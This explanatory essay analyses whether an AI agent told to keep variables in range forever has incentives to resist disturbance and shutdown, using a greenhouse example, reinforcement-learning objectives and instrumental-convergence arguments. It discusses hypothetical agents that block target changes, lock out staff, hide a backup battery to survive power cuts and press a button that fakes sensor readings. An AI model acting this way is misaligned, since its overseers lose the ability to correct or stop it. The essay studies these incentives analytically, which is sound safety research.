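# Whether an AI agent told to keep variables in range forever will resist disturbance and shutdown

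## What a set-point agent is, and why shutdown is in question

A set-point agent is an AI system whose objective is to keep one or more variables at a target value or within a target range, called the set point, instead of making some quantity as large as possible. A household thermostat is a simple relative of such an agent, and the human body does something similar when it holds its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Set points interest AI safety researchers because much of their worry concerns agents that maximise. An agent told to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel and more time. The job of keeping a room at 20 °C also has no end date, even though it seems done once the room reaches that temperature, because the temperature may change by tomorrow.

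The idea comes from physiology, where it is called homeostasis. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, defines it as a self-regulating process by which living systems stay stable while adjusting to changing external conditions. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because he meant stability within a range of values. Billman describes the process as a loop in which a sensor monitors the variable, a comparator measures the gap between the reading and the set point, and an effector, such as a heater or a sweat gland, acts to close the gap.

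### The greenhouse

Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse with the objective of keeping the air between 18 and 22 °C. It reads the thermometers and controls a heater and some roof vents. Staff open doors and occasionally change the target, and any of them can cut the agent's power at a wall switch.

The deviation, written D, is how far the variable is from its set point. For a range, D is most naturally read as zero anywhere inside the range and the distance to the nearer edge outside it. The greenhouse has D = 3 at 15 °C, D = 1.5 at 23.5 °C, and D = 0 at 19 °C or 21 °C. Researchers in homeostatic reinforcement learning, who train artificial agents on this physiological model, use a similar quantity. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes a "drive function" that is never negative, such as the distance between the agent's internal state and its set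 point, and a reward for reducing it.

A disturbance is anything other than the agent's own action that pushes the variable away from its set point. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a book on the study of self-regulating systems, Ashby defines a disturbance as whatever moves a system from one state to another, and adds that nobody can call a system stable without specifying the disturbances. A pencil standing on its square-cut base stays up after a tilt of 1° but may fall at 5°. An engineer who calls a radio circuit stable means that it withstands ordinary voltage fluctuations, not lightning. Someone who tells an agent to keep a greenhouse in range is presumably thinking of weather and open doors, but the instruction contains no list of disturbances.

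That omission matters because the staff can do three different things to the agent. The first is to disturb the temperature, for example by opening a door in January, and the heater then makes up the lost heat. The second is to change the target. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2019) lists reducing the effect of disturbances and following command signals as separate requirements on a controller, and some controllers have a separate part for each. A thermostat doesn't resist a new target, because no part of it compares the new target with the old one. An agent that plans ahead to satisfy a fixed objective may resist. If its objective is to keep the greenhouse at 18 to 22 °C and the staff enter 12 to 16 °C, the change would make the greenhouse too cold by that objective. The third is to cut the power, which removes the controller and leaves the temperature to the weather.

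Ashby also warned that stability can be unwelcome. Burning petrol returns to the lit state after a disturbance, which is a problem for a fireman trying to put it out. A greenhouse would be stable in the same unwelcome way if it warmed back up to 20 °C when the staff were trying to chill it to kill a pest.

An animal regulates its body temperature in order to stay alive. The greenhouse agent regulates air that is not part of it, and if it has any reason to stay on, it is to keep regulating the temperature. The comparison with living things alone therefore does not show that a set-point agent will protect itself. Any argument that it will has to be based on the agent's objective.

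### Terms from reinforcement learning

Most formal work on the question uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the standard model, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the greenhouse, the state includes the temperature, the weather, which doors are open and whether the agent has power. An action might be "heater on, vents shut", and the reward might be 1 for each step in range and 0 for each step outside it. The agent actually observes a thermometer reading rather than the temperature itself, and a variant called the partially observable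 Markov decision process accounts for this difference.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, and someone has to decide how much the distant future counts. The usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If the greenhouse agent earns a reward of 1 per step and stays in range forever, its total discounted reward is 1/(1 − γ). That is 10 when γ is 0.9, 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. A more patient agent, meaning one with a higher γ, therefore has more reward to lose from anything that ends the run.

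Without discounting, the sum of rewards over an endless run may be infinite, and then we can't use totals to tell good policies from bad ones. *Learning Efficient Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a common remedy, which is to use the average reward per step. Over an endless run, nothing temporary affects this average. A policy that lets the tomatoes freeze for a month and then holds 20 °C forever has the same average reward as one that holds 20 °C from the start.

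The usual model of shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent never leaves and which yields no further reward. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) treats it as a state in which every action leads back to the same state with a reward of 0. Whether an agent does better by entering that state depends on its other rewards. An agent that gets 1 for each step in range would give up all its future reward, but an agent that can only lose points is better off there. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an optimal agent that steers itself into shutdown because its rewards are negative everywhere except in a zero-reward shutdown state.

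### Why most goals seem to favour staying on

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it helps achieve a goal. The greenhouse agent's final goal is about air temperature and doesn't mention the power switch, so any reason it has to guard the switch is instrumental.

The classic argument holds that nearly every goal gives an agent reasons to resist shutdown. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot because it sounds so harmless. The robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so it gives a very low rating to actions that would allow this and will act to prevent them. It will also seek computing power and money, since both help it play. None of this requires the robot to fear death or dislike people. In a later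 post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said that systems will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) mentions exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but Omohundro thought these were irrelevant to most real systems.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the argument its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. These aims include self-preservation, gaining resources, improving technology and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody says people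 have a drive to file their tax returns; they file because not filing causes trouble for almost everything else they care about.

If the greenhouse agent is off on a January night, the heater stays off and the air falls out of range, so the agent has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to acquire a second heater and a backup generator, because they would make the greenhouse less likely to get too cold. And if the staff change the target to 14 °C, the agent will hold the air at a temperature that fails its present objective, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

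Each step, though, depends on an unstated condition. The agent has a reason to stay on only if nobody else would do the job as well. If the staff replace it with a better agent that has the same set point, the tomatoes are fine and the objective is still met. Bostrom similarly notes that software agents can copy themselves or move between machines, so the survival of one particular copy need not matter much to them. Much therefore depends on whether the goal is worded as "the air stays in range", which a successor could satisfy, or "you keep the air in range", which only the original agent could. For the second kind of goal, *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a shorter argument that doesn't rely on any general tendency among goals. If a goal requires the agent to operate for some period, shutting it down before the period ends lowers attainment by definition, and when the period is forever,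 this is true of any shutdown.

The other condition is that further safeguards have little downside for the agent. Bostrom argued that modest goals offer less protection than one might hope. Even a superintelligence that cared only about one small volume of space would have reason to gather resources from far outside it to build ever stronger defences around it. An agent whose whole goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on checking forever that it had made 32. But the paperclip example assumes that extra checking has no downside that matters to the agent, and Bostrom's case for endless defences assumes that resources keep getting easier to obtain. He also acknowledged that agents without an easy way to expand may find it not worth the trouble. A greenhouse controller with one heater and two vents is such an agent.

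If the argument holds even for some capable systems, it undermines a common safety plan. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers this plan, which is to test AI systems for dangerously high general capability and shut down any that have it. By the time a system tests positive, it may already be able to prevent its shutdown.

### Two expectations about the same agent

Some proponents of set-point goals expect them to avoid most of this. In their view, an agent whose variables are all in range has nothing left to gain, because D is zero and cannot go lower. The agent would rest and have no use for a second generator.

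The rival expectation is that the agent will resist disturbance and shutdown because it must keep D at zero forever. Even if the temperature is in range tonight, a storm could disturb it next winter, or a colleague might one day switch the agent off. On this view, the agent's task includes guarding against those threats, and doing so now if later would be too late.

Both sides can have in mind the same greenhouse at 20 °C and still disagree about whether the agent's score depends on today's deviation or on the expected deviation over all future days. The instruction "keep it in range" doesn't specify which.

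### What would serve the objective and what the system does

A sound argument that an action would serve an agent's objective does not show that a trained system will take it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help a wide range of goals succeed, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals can likewise leave a useful means unused. Goal Pursuit also doesn't specify how far an agent would go, so an agent could seek a spare heater without trying to disempower humanity.

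The way developers build AI systems widens the gap. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out that developers often train a system by reinforcement learning, stop early, and deploy it with its parameters frozen. Such a system is not explicitly optimising any objective when it runs, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. So a proof that locking the door lowers expected deviation shows that the training reward favours locking it, provided the training included a door to lock, but does not show that a greenhouse system trained in this way will do so. The theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues on power-seeking are also about incentives in this sense, while tests on trained models measure behaviour.

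### Control, interference and shutdown

Discussions of "power-seeking" tend to run together three questions that can have different answers for the same agent.

One question is whether the agent has reason to control its surroundings. Every set-point agent does to some extent, since it has to control a variable. It is unclear how far that control would spread. For example, it might extend from the heater to the insulation, and from there perhaps to the local power supply.

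Interference means, more narrowly, stopping people or natural processes from changing things they would otherwise have changed. An agent that adds insulation extends its control without interfering with anybody, but it interferes if it locks the doors during working hours or disables the panel where staff enter a new target, even if the temperature ends up the same.

Shutdown avoidance concerns only attempts to switch the agent off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes the design problem as building an agent that shuts down when asked, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement makes the problem difficult, because a greenhouse agent that never did anything would satisfy the other two. Thorstad also ties the problem to particular circumstances, reasoning that the desirable response to a shutdown request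 may vary with the situation.

An agent can resist disturbance without resisting shutdown, or resist shutdown while tolerating some disturbances. If the objective assigns zero deviation to the off state, the agent may lock every door in the building to prevent disturbances and still have no reason to interfere with its off switch. If the objective penalizes the off state as heavily as a frozen greenhouse, the agent may leave the doors open, because the heater can compensate, but install a hidden battery to keep itself running if someone cuts the power.

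## Five ways to write "keep it in range forever" as an objective

A designer who wants a greenhouse kept at 18 to 22 °C forever has to express that goal as a number for the agent to maximize or minimize. There are at least five reasonable ways to do this, and they can rank the same policies differently. Below, D(t) is the deviation at step t, γ is the discount factor, and E[…] is the average over random outcomes.

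- Discounted deviation: minimise E[D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + …].
- Reduction reward: pay the agent D(t) − D(t+1) at each step, and maximise E[(D(0) − D(1)) + γ(D(1) − D(2)) + γ²(D(2) − D(3)) + …].
- Time in range: maximise the limit, as T grows, of E[number of the first T steps with D = 0] / T.
- Time to first exit: maximise E[τ], where τ is the first step at which D is above zero.
- Never leaving: maximise the probability that D(t) = 0 at every step, without end.

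Suppose a leaky greenhouse dips 0.5 °C below its range for one hour in every ten, forever. A brittle greenhouse stays in range until its heater fails, which has a 0.001 chance of happening each hour, and is then 10 °C too cold permanently. In the long run, the leaky greenhouse is in range 90% of the time and the brittle one 0%, since its heater is certain to fail eventually. With hourly steps and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted deviation is about 4.7 for the leaky greenhouse and 90 for the brittle one. An agent that maximises time to first exit would pick the brittle greenhouse, which stays in range for 1,000 hours on average before its first exit, compared with ten for the leaky one. An agent that maximises the chance of never leaving the range would have no preference, because both greenhouses are certain to leave it eventually.

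### Paying for each reduction in deviation

The reduction reward comes from a theory of animal motivation. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that food is rewarding to an animal to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set point. They then showed that an animal collecting as much of this reward as possible also keeps its discounted deviations as small as possible. The proof takes a few lines. Call the discounted return R and write it out:

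R = [D(0) − D(1)] + γ[D(1) − D(2)] + γ²[D(2) − D(3)] + …

Every deviation after D(0) appears twice. D(1) appears once with a weight of −1 and once with +γ, D(2) with −γ and +γ², and so on. Collecting the terms gives

R = D(0) − (1 − γ)[D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …]

The agent can't change D(0), its starting deviation. As long as γ is below 1, the factor (1 − γ) is positive, so the agent can raise R only by shrinking the bracket, which is the discounted sum of later deviations. Maximizing the reduction reward is therefore equivalent to minimizing discounted deviation.

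Suppose a greenhouse starts at 15 °C, so that D(0) = 3, and its heater adds 1 °C per step. An agent that heats at once receives a reward of 1 on each of the first three steps. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the identity gives the same result, 3 − 0.1 × (2 + 0.9) = 2.71. An agent that waits three steps before heating receives the same rewards later, so their discounted sum is only about 1.98.

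With γ = 1 the difference disappears. Over a run of T steps the intermediate terms all cancel, leaving

R = D(0) − D(T)

so both agents score 3, and so would one that let the tomatoes freeze for a month and warmed the air just before the end. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's hill walk between a drop-off point and a pick-up point, with a reward for each metre of descent and an equal penalty for each metre of climb. Without discounting, the total depends only on the heights of the two end points. With discounting, the best plan is to descend early, spend as long as possible at the bottom and climb back at the last moment.

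They conclude that discounting is necessary for keeping the body stable. The algebra supports this only if the agent's reward is the reduction in deviation. An agent penalized by D at every step of a fixed growing season would prefer a warm greenhouse to a frozen one even without discounting. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, repeat that the proof requires discounting and mention a link to reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. That link helps explain what discounting does. The reward D(t) − D(t+1) splits into D(t) − γD(t+1) and −(1 − γ)D(t+1). The discounted sum of the first part over an endless run is always D(0), whatever the agent does. Only the second part gives the agent a reason to stay in range. It is a small penalty for each step spent out of range, and it is zero at γ = 1.

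Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, carried the result over to continuous time. Their reward is the rate at which the deviation is falling, and integration by parts gives

V = D(now) + ln(γ) × J

where V is the discounted future reward and J is the discounted future deviation. Since ln(γ) is negative for γ below 1, maximising V again minimises J. They also noticed that in the original model the internal state stays put when the agent does nothing. Such an agent has to reach its set point only once and can then stop acting. Laurencon and colleagues added a drift, so that the state wanders off by itself, as a greenhouse does in winter. Without some drift or disturbance there is nothing to "keep", and the task is just to get there.

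### What happens when the run ends

Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers only paths that finish at the set point. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives the version for a run that stops anywhere, after T steps:

R = D(0) − (1 − γ)[D(1) + γD(2) + … + γ^(T−2) D(T−1)] − γ^(T−1) D(T)

The last deviation is no longer multiplied by (1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 it counts 100 times as much as it would at an ordinary step. The penalty is the same as if the greenhouse stayed at that temperature forever. This matters if the run ends because someone switches the agent off.

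Because D is never negative, the formula also caps the return at D(0), so an agent that starts in range can get a return of at most zero. It can't increase its return by opening the vents to cool the air and then warming it again, because cooling by 1 °C subtracts 1 and rewarming a step later adds back only γ. This is one reason to expect bounded objectives to be hard to exploit.

Metoyer tested that expectation. The agents had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They could also earn a reduction reward of up to 0.75 per episode by relieving three "needs". Some agents had an extra action that reset the needs to zero, as if the greenhouse agent had a button that made the thermometer read 20 °C. With the button, 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In all 200 layouts that Metoyer sampled, at least one route to the goal scored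 more than 0.75, the most a failed episode could earn, so the reward did not favour giving up. The best policy would have pressed the button once or twice and still reached the goal, but the trained agents kept acting almost at random. They failed to learn the best policy, so a proof about that policy could not have predicted the result.

Researchers also combine these readings in a single system. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained simulated agents on the reduction reward, but in one environment they ended the episode as soon as either agent's energy left the range from −1 to 1. They judged the agents by how long the episodes lasted, which is closer to time to first exit. Both the reward and the stopping rule affect what such an agent has reason to do.

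D can also be defined in different ways. Keramati and Gutkin's D adds up the gaps of several variables and can give large gaps extra weight. When it does, their simulated animals prefer a steady supply of food to a risky one with the same average. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) distinguishes a two-sided set point from a penalty on shortage alone. The one-sided penalty gives a sated agent no reason to return to the threshold of hunger. A greenhouse designer likewise has to decide whether to penalize 25 °C for being too warm.

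### Time in range and time to first exit

An agent that maximises the long-run fraction of time it spends in range can have any number of accidents and still score well, provided they become rare enough. A greenhouse that is out of range for one hour a year scores 99.99%, whether the air in that hour is at 17 °C or −10 °C. But a heater failure that nobody can ever repair brings the score down to zero, even if it comes after a century in range.

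Time to first exit is an established objective in engineering. *Continuous Optimization-Based Drift Counteraction Optimal Control* (2021) applies it to the orientation of a spacecraft, where the controller is designed to keep the state within a prescribed set for as long as possible. A greenhouse agent with a half-empty fuel tank and no delivery coming would have a similar problem, and it would do best to save fuel by holding the air at 18 °C rather than 20 °C.

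With a constant hazard h, the expected time to first exit is 1/h, so halving the hazard from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises the score from 1,000 steps to 2,000. Nothing after the exit affects the score, so an agent with only this objective has no reason to relight the heater once the air has dropped to 17.9 °C, though whoever told it to "keep it in range" presumably wanted it to. Any nonzero chance of never leaving the range also makes the expected time to exit infinite, so a policy with a 1% chance gets the same score as one with a 99% chance.

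### States from which the range can hold forever

An agent can be in range now and still be unable to stay there. At dusk in January, with the air at 19 °C and an empty fuel tank, D is zero, but the greenhouse temperature will leave its range whatever the agent does. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from the 1970s on, addresses this problem with the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can keep the system within its limits forever. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates the kernel with a toy spaceship that has a few numbered states. States 1, 2 and 3 are in the kernel. In state 4 the ship has not failed yet, but no action can save it. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that telling a controller to avoid failure at each step is therefore not enough, because it may reach a point where no action satisfies the instruction.

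*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes how to find the viability kernel by elimination. The method starts with every state that is in range, then repeatedly removes those from which no action is certain to lead to another state in the set. After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay in range for k more steps. Under mild conditions on the range, the actions and the dynamics, the sets shrink towards the kernel. For example, on a freezing night, a greenhouse with six hours of fuel stays in the set for six rounds and is removed in the seventh. If no fuel will ever arrive and the cold never lifts, every starting fuel level is eventually removed and the kernel is empty. If the agent can always order more fuel and have it within five hours, the greenhouse remains in the kernel.

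When outcomes depend on chance, "can keep" needs a definition. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires the agent to avoid failure with probability 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires it to succeed whatever disturbances an adversary chooses, so the kernel depends on which disturbances are listed. If the list includes a staff member turning the agent off at the wall switch, and the air would then leave its range, the kernel contains no state in which the switch works.

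Often no policy can guarantee that a variable will stay in range forever. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) give an example in which an agent must keep a number between −1 and 1. At each step it picks a value, and random noise from a standard bell curve then shifts the result. Its best policy is to pick zero every time, but the number still lands outside the range about 32% of the time, so the chance of lasting ten steps is roughly 2%. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) claims more generally that a system exposed to unbounded disturbances will leave any bounded set with probability 1, given endless time. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) allows for special cases, such as noise whose effect on the system is limited.

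Engineers usually respond by replacing "forever" with a finite horizon. Cosner and colleagues bound the chance of leaving the range within K steps, and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly uses a finite-horizon kernel, which excludes states from which failure within that horizon is unavoidable with high probability. This option isn't available to a set-point agent whose objective is to stay in range forever.

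### The chance of never leaving

*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) writes the probability of staying in a safe set for a given number of steps as the average of a product, with one factor per step that is 1 in range and 0 outside. A single step out of range makes the product for the whole run 0, whereas it would lower a sum by only 1.

With a constant hazard of 0.001 per step, the chance of lasting 1,000 steps is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps it is about 1 in 22,000, and for an endless run it is zero. A smaller hazard only delays failure. At one in a billion per hour, the greenhouse would last about 114,000 years on average, but its score would still be zero. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, show that the score can jump in this way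 for a large class of random systems. If a system is certain to stay in its range from some starting state, adding any fixed chance per step of being thrown out, however tiny, reduces the probability of staying forever from one to zero. They also prove that, for a bounded range that includes its edges and under a continuity condition, this probability is above zero only if the range contains a region that the system never leaves once inside.

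A policy can still do better than zero if it makes the hazard fall over time. Write h(t) for the hazard at step t, given that the greenhouse has stayed in range so far. The chance of never leaving is then

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) × …

and this is above zero only if the hazards add up to a finite total. If the agent starts at 0.001 and halves the hazard every 1,000 steps, the total is 2 and the chance of lasting forever is about 13.5%. A slow decline isn't enough. With hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total is infinite and an exit is certain, even though the expected time to that exit is also infinite.

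Maximising the chance of never leaving the range demands more control than any other reading. An agent that maximises time in range can tolerate recurring leaks if it fixes each one, and an agent that maximises time to first exit benefits from any reduction in the hazard. To have any chance of never leaving, an agent must either remove each source of risk completely or keep reducing it forever, and fast enough. The engineers' impossibility results assume that the controller can't change the strength of disturbances, but an agent that can add insulation or lock doors may be able to.

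Where no such policy exists, all policies score zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer a heater that lasts a century to one that lasts a week. But if the agent sees a 1% chance that some scheme would make the hazards shrink fast enough, that scheme is its best option, because everything else still scores zero. This holds however much fuel the scheme uses or trouble it causes the staff.

| Reading | What has little or no effect on the score | What affects the score most |
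|---|---|---|
| Discounted deviation | Events so far ahead that γ has shrunk their weight to almost nothing | Large or lasting deviations that come soon |
| Reduction reward | The same for γ below 1; at γ = 1, everything between the start and the end | The same for γ below 1; in a run that stops, also the deviation at the end |
| Time in range | Any temporary exit, and how far out of range the variable goes | Disturbances that keep recurring, and permanent loss of control |
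| Time to first exit | Everything after the first exit, including recovery | Whatever is most likely to cause the first exit |
| Never leaving | How long a run lasts, if it ends at all | Any hazard that doesn't fade, however small |

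## From correcting disturbances to preventing them

On nearly all of these readings, an agent scores better by preventing a disturbance than by repairing the damage, as long as prevention takes little effort. A thermostat never prevents disturbances because it lacks the knowledge and equipment to do so. An agent can respond in five ways, most of which require something that the simpler ones don't.

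### Five responses to a cold greenhouse

The simplest way to handle a disturbance is to correct the error after it appears, which takes only a loop of sensor, comparator and effector. In Ashby's example, someone walks towards a thermostatically controlled water bath with a cold flask, but the thermostat gets no information about the flask until the water starts to cool. The controller detects disturbances only through the changes they make to the temperature, so the better it holds the temperature, the less information it gets about them. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) concludes that a regulator of this kind always leaves some variation.

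A target range makes this less of a problem, because the temperature can vary inside the range while D stays at zero. Suppose the heater takes 20 minutes to have any effect, and the air loses 0.1 °C a minute on an ordinary night. A thermostat that switches on at 18 °C lets the air fall to 16 °C, but one that switches on at 20 °C keeps it just in range. If someone wedges a door open, the air loses 0.3 °C a minute and drops by 6 °C before the heater helps. Even a thermostat that switches on at 22 °C, the top of the range, then lets the air fall to 16 °C.

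A forecast would solve this. The agent has to observe the cause as well as the effect and have a model that connects them, such as "deliveries come at eight and cool the air by 6 °C". It can then start the heater at 7:40. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow. When its blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but this error-correcting reflex is only a reserve. If an experimenter blows ice-cold air past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because the skin senses the cold and the nervous system reacts early.

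Acting on a forecast takes fuel and working equipment, so an agent may also store reserves, such as a full tank, a second heater or money for repairs. To do this, it needs storage space, a supply, and an objective that includes nights far enough in the future. It doesn't need a good model, because a full tank helps against a frost, a door wedged open or a broken pane whether or not the agent predicted them.

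Removing the source of the disturbance requires more specific knowledge. To keep out the cold air that staff let in, the agent has to know that they open the door, and it needs a lock it can operate. Ashby contrasts the tortoise, whose shell blocks blows passively, with the fencer, who wears no armour and parries. Insulation works like the shell and the heater like the parry, but neither stops the staff from opening the door. Locking the door is interference because it does stop them. Researchers have studied similar behaviour in small simulated grid worlds.

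Finally, the agent can protect the controller itself, for example with a hidden battery or a copy on another machine. To do this, it needs a model of the greenhouse that includes the agent as a component whose failure would let the air get cold. A thermostat has no such model. Whether the battery improves the agent's score also depends on how its objective scores states in which the agent is off.

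Agents don't have to acquire these responses in order. An agent with no fuel tank may still control the door lock, and one that controls only a heater can't lock anyone out, however well it forecasts.

### More disturbances call for more options

Ashby's law of requisite variety gives one reason why better regulation tends to need more options. Ashby presents it as a game on a table. The world picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, which stands for a response, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose no outcome appears twice in any column, so that under a fixed response every disturbance has a different result. With r rows and c columns, the regulator can't reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, this becomes

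V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

A greenhouse agent with 12 possible disturbances and three heater settings would thus have to accept at least four different temperatures. If only one of those is acceptable, the agent could ask for nine more settings or add insulation. Ashby extends the law to cases where k disturbances have the same result under the same response, which lowers the limit to r/(kc). Insulation that made k equal to four would lower it to one. Locking doors and vents until only three disturbances were left would do the same. Ashby's statement of the law takes the disturbances as given, but an agent that controls the locks could reduce their number, and the law gives no reason to prefer adding heater settings.

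The law only sets a lower limit on the number of responses needed. Having twelve settings doesn't help in July if all of them heat the greenhouse. The law also counts disturbances regardless of their size, but a greenhouse needs no response to a thousand different draughts if all of them are too weak to push the air out of range. Ashby was clear that the law doesn't depend on experiment, because it concerns how one can fill in a rectangular table. We can't use it to work out how much variety a real greenhouse faces.

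Ashby also concluded that if a regulator can cancel every disturbance for any target, whoever sets the target has complete control over the outcome. The heaters and vents that let an agent hold 20 °C through a storm also let it deliver 14 °C when the staff ask. More options therefore give the staff more control as long as the agent treats a new target as an instruction, but an agent that resists the change can use the same options against them.

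### What a regulator has to know

Conant and Ashby's title is a claim about knowledge, that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. They prove something narrower. They judge a regulator by the entropy of its outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs. They allow a regulator to respond at random, with fixed odds for each state of the system, and prove that the simplest of the best regulators has only one response to each state.

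To see why, suppose that in some state a supposedly best regulator sometimes heats and sometimes opens the vents, with different results. We could lower the entropy by shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the overall odds of the two results more unequal, so the regulator wasn't the best. All the responses a best regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and we can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy.

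A "model" in this sense is a rule that assigns a response to each state. A thermostat that heats below 19 °C and turns off above it is a model, and so is a machine that always does the same thing, if no other behavior would work better. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that more complicated regulators, which are not models, can be equally successful. Low entropy only means that the temperature is constant, so a greenhouse stuck at 5 °C has low entropy even though it is too cold for tomatoes.

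More than 1,700 works cite the Good Regulator paper, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but people still argue over whether it shows what its title claims. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth says it may have the "most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he has seen. He offers a repaired version, in which an information bottleneck can force a regulator to build a real internal model. Roughly, a greenhouse agent that sees a month of readings but can carry forward only a few numbers has to choose numbers that summarise the state of the greenhouse.

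Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every good regulator by changing what it means to have a model. They start from the combined states of agent and environment and mark some of these as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good states that the combined system never leaves once inside. This set resembles the viability kernel, except that the agent's rule is already fixed. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. The theorem guarantees that these beliefs remain consistent as the agent acts and senses. For example, if a thermostat's heater is on only while the air is between 18 and 20 °C, the observer can read "heater on" as the belief that the air is in that range.

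Such beliefs may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which holds a door open without sensing anything. The theorem lets an observer attribute a belief to the doorstop, but that belief never changes. A detective, at the other extreme, depends on every clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designing a regulator must always begin with making a model. They prove their theorem only for deterministic systems, and say it isn't obvious how to extend the proof to random ones, such as a greenhouse in real weather.

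None of these theorems shows that a set-point agent must know much about the world. An agent needs a richer model when the right response depends on something the thermometer doesn't show, such as whether a delivery is due. But an agent that can predict when the staff will open the door already has most of the knowledge it would need to stop them, and may lack only access to the lock.

### A maximiser in disguise?

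Even an agent with access to the lock might leave it alone. Two users of LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of AI and rationality, disagreed about this. One, faul_sname, wrote that after well over a decade on the site they still did not understand why agents should come closer to single-minded pursuit of one goal as they become more capable. Instead, faul_sname had in mind a set-point agent with several drives. When water runs low, one drive switches on, the agent gets more water, and the drive switches off. Such an agent might betray a partner, but at predictable moments, such as when it is thirsty and the partner stands between it and the water. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, might cooperate for decades and then betray its partner for 0.01% more paperclips.

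Thane Ruthenis replied that if such an agent acts to lower its future chance of losing balance, or to stay in balance for longer, it is an unbounded maximiser "under a paper-thin disguise". Otherwise, Ruthenis argued, it is probably not a powerful agent, because Ruthenis took power to mean the ability to steer distant parts of the world into some target state. An agent that only corrects small disturbances after they happen has little use for that ability. Ruthenis granted that someone might deliberately design an agent with advanced abilities and short-sighted goals, but thought that crude selection or optimisation pressures would fail to give such an agent advanced skills.

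In response, faul_sname described a drive that is based on predictions but still turns off. If the agent's internal simulation predicts an observation outside acceptable bounds, the agent acts until the prediction is back within them. This drive lowers the chance of imbalance only when that chance is above a threshold, and it is one of several drives.

Suppose two greenhouse agents both forecast a 0.4% chance that the air will leave its range this week, and that locking the door would cut this to 0.3% with no downside. An agent that minimises the chance locks the door, while one that acts only when the chance is above 1% does nothing. So Ruthenis's question has a third possible answer. We could still say the threshold agent maximises a score that is 1 when the forecast is at or below 1% and 0 otherwise, but calling it a maximiser no longer lets us predict that it will lock the door, because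 its score for the week is already as high as it can go.

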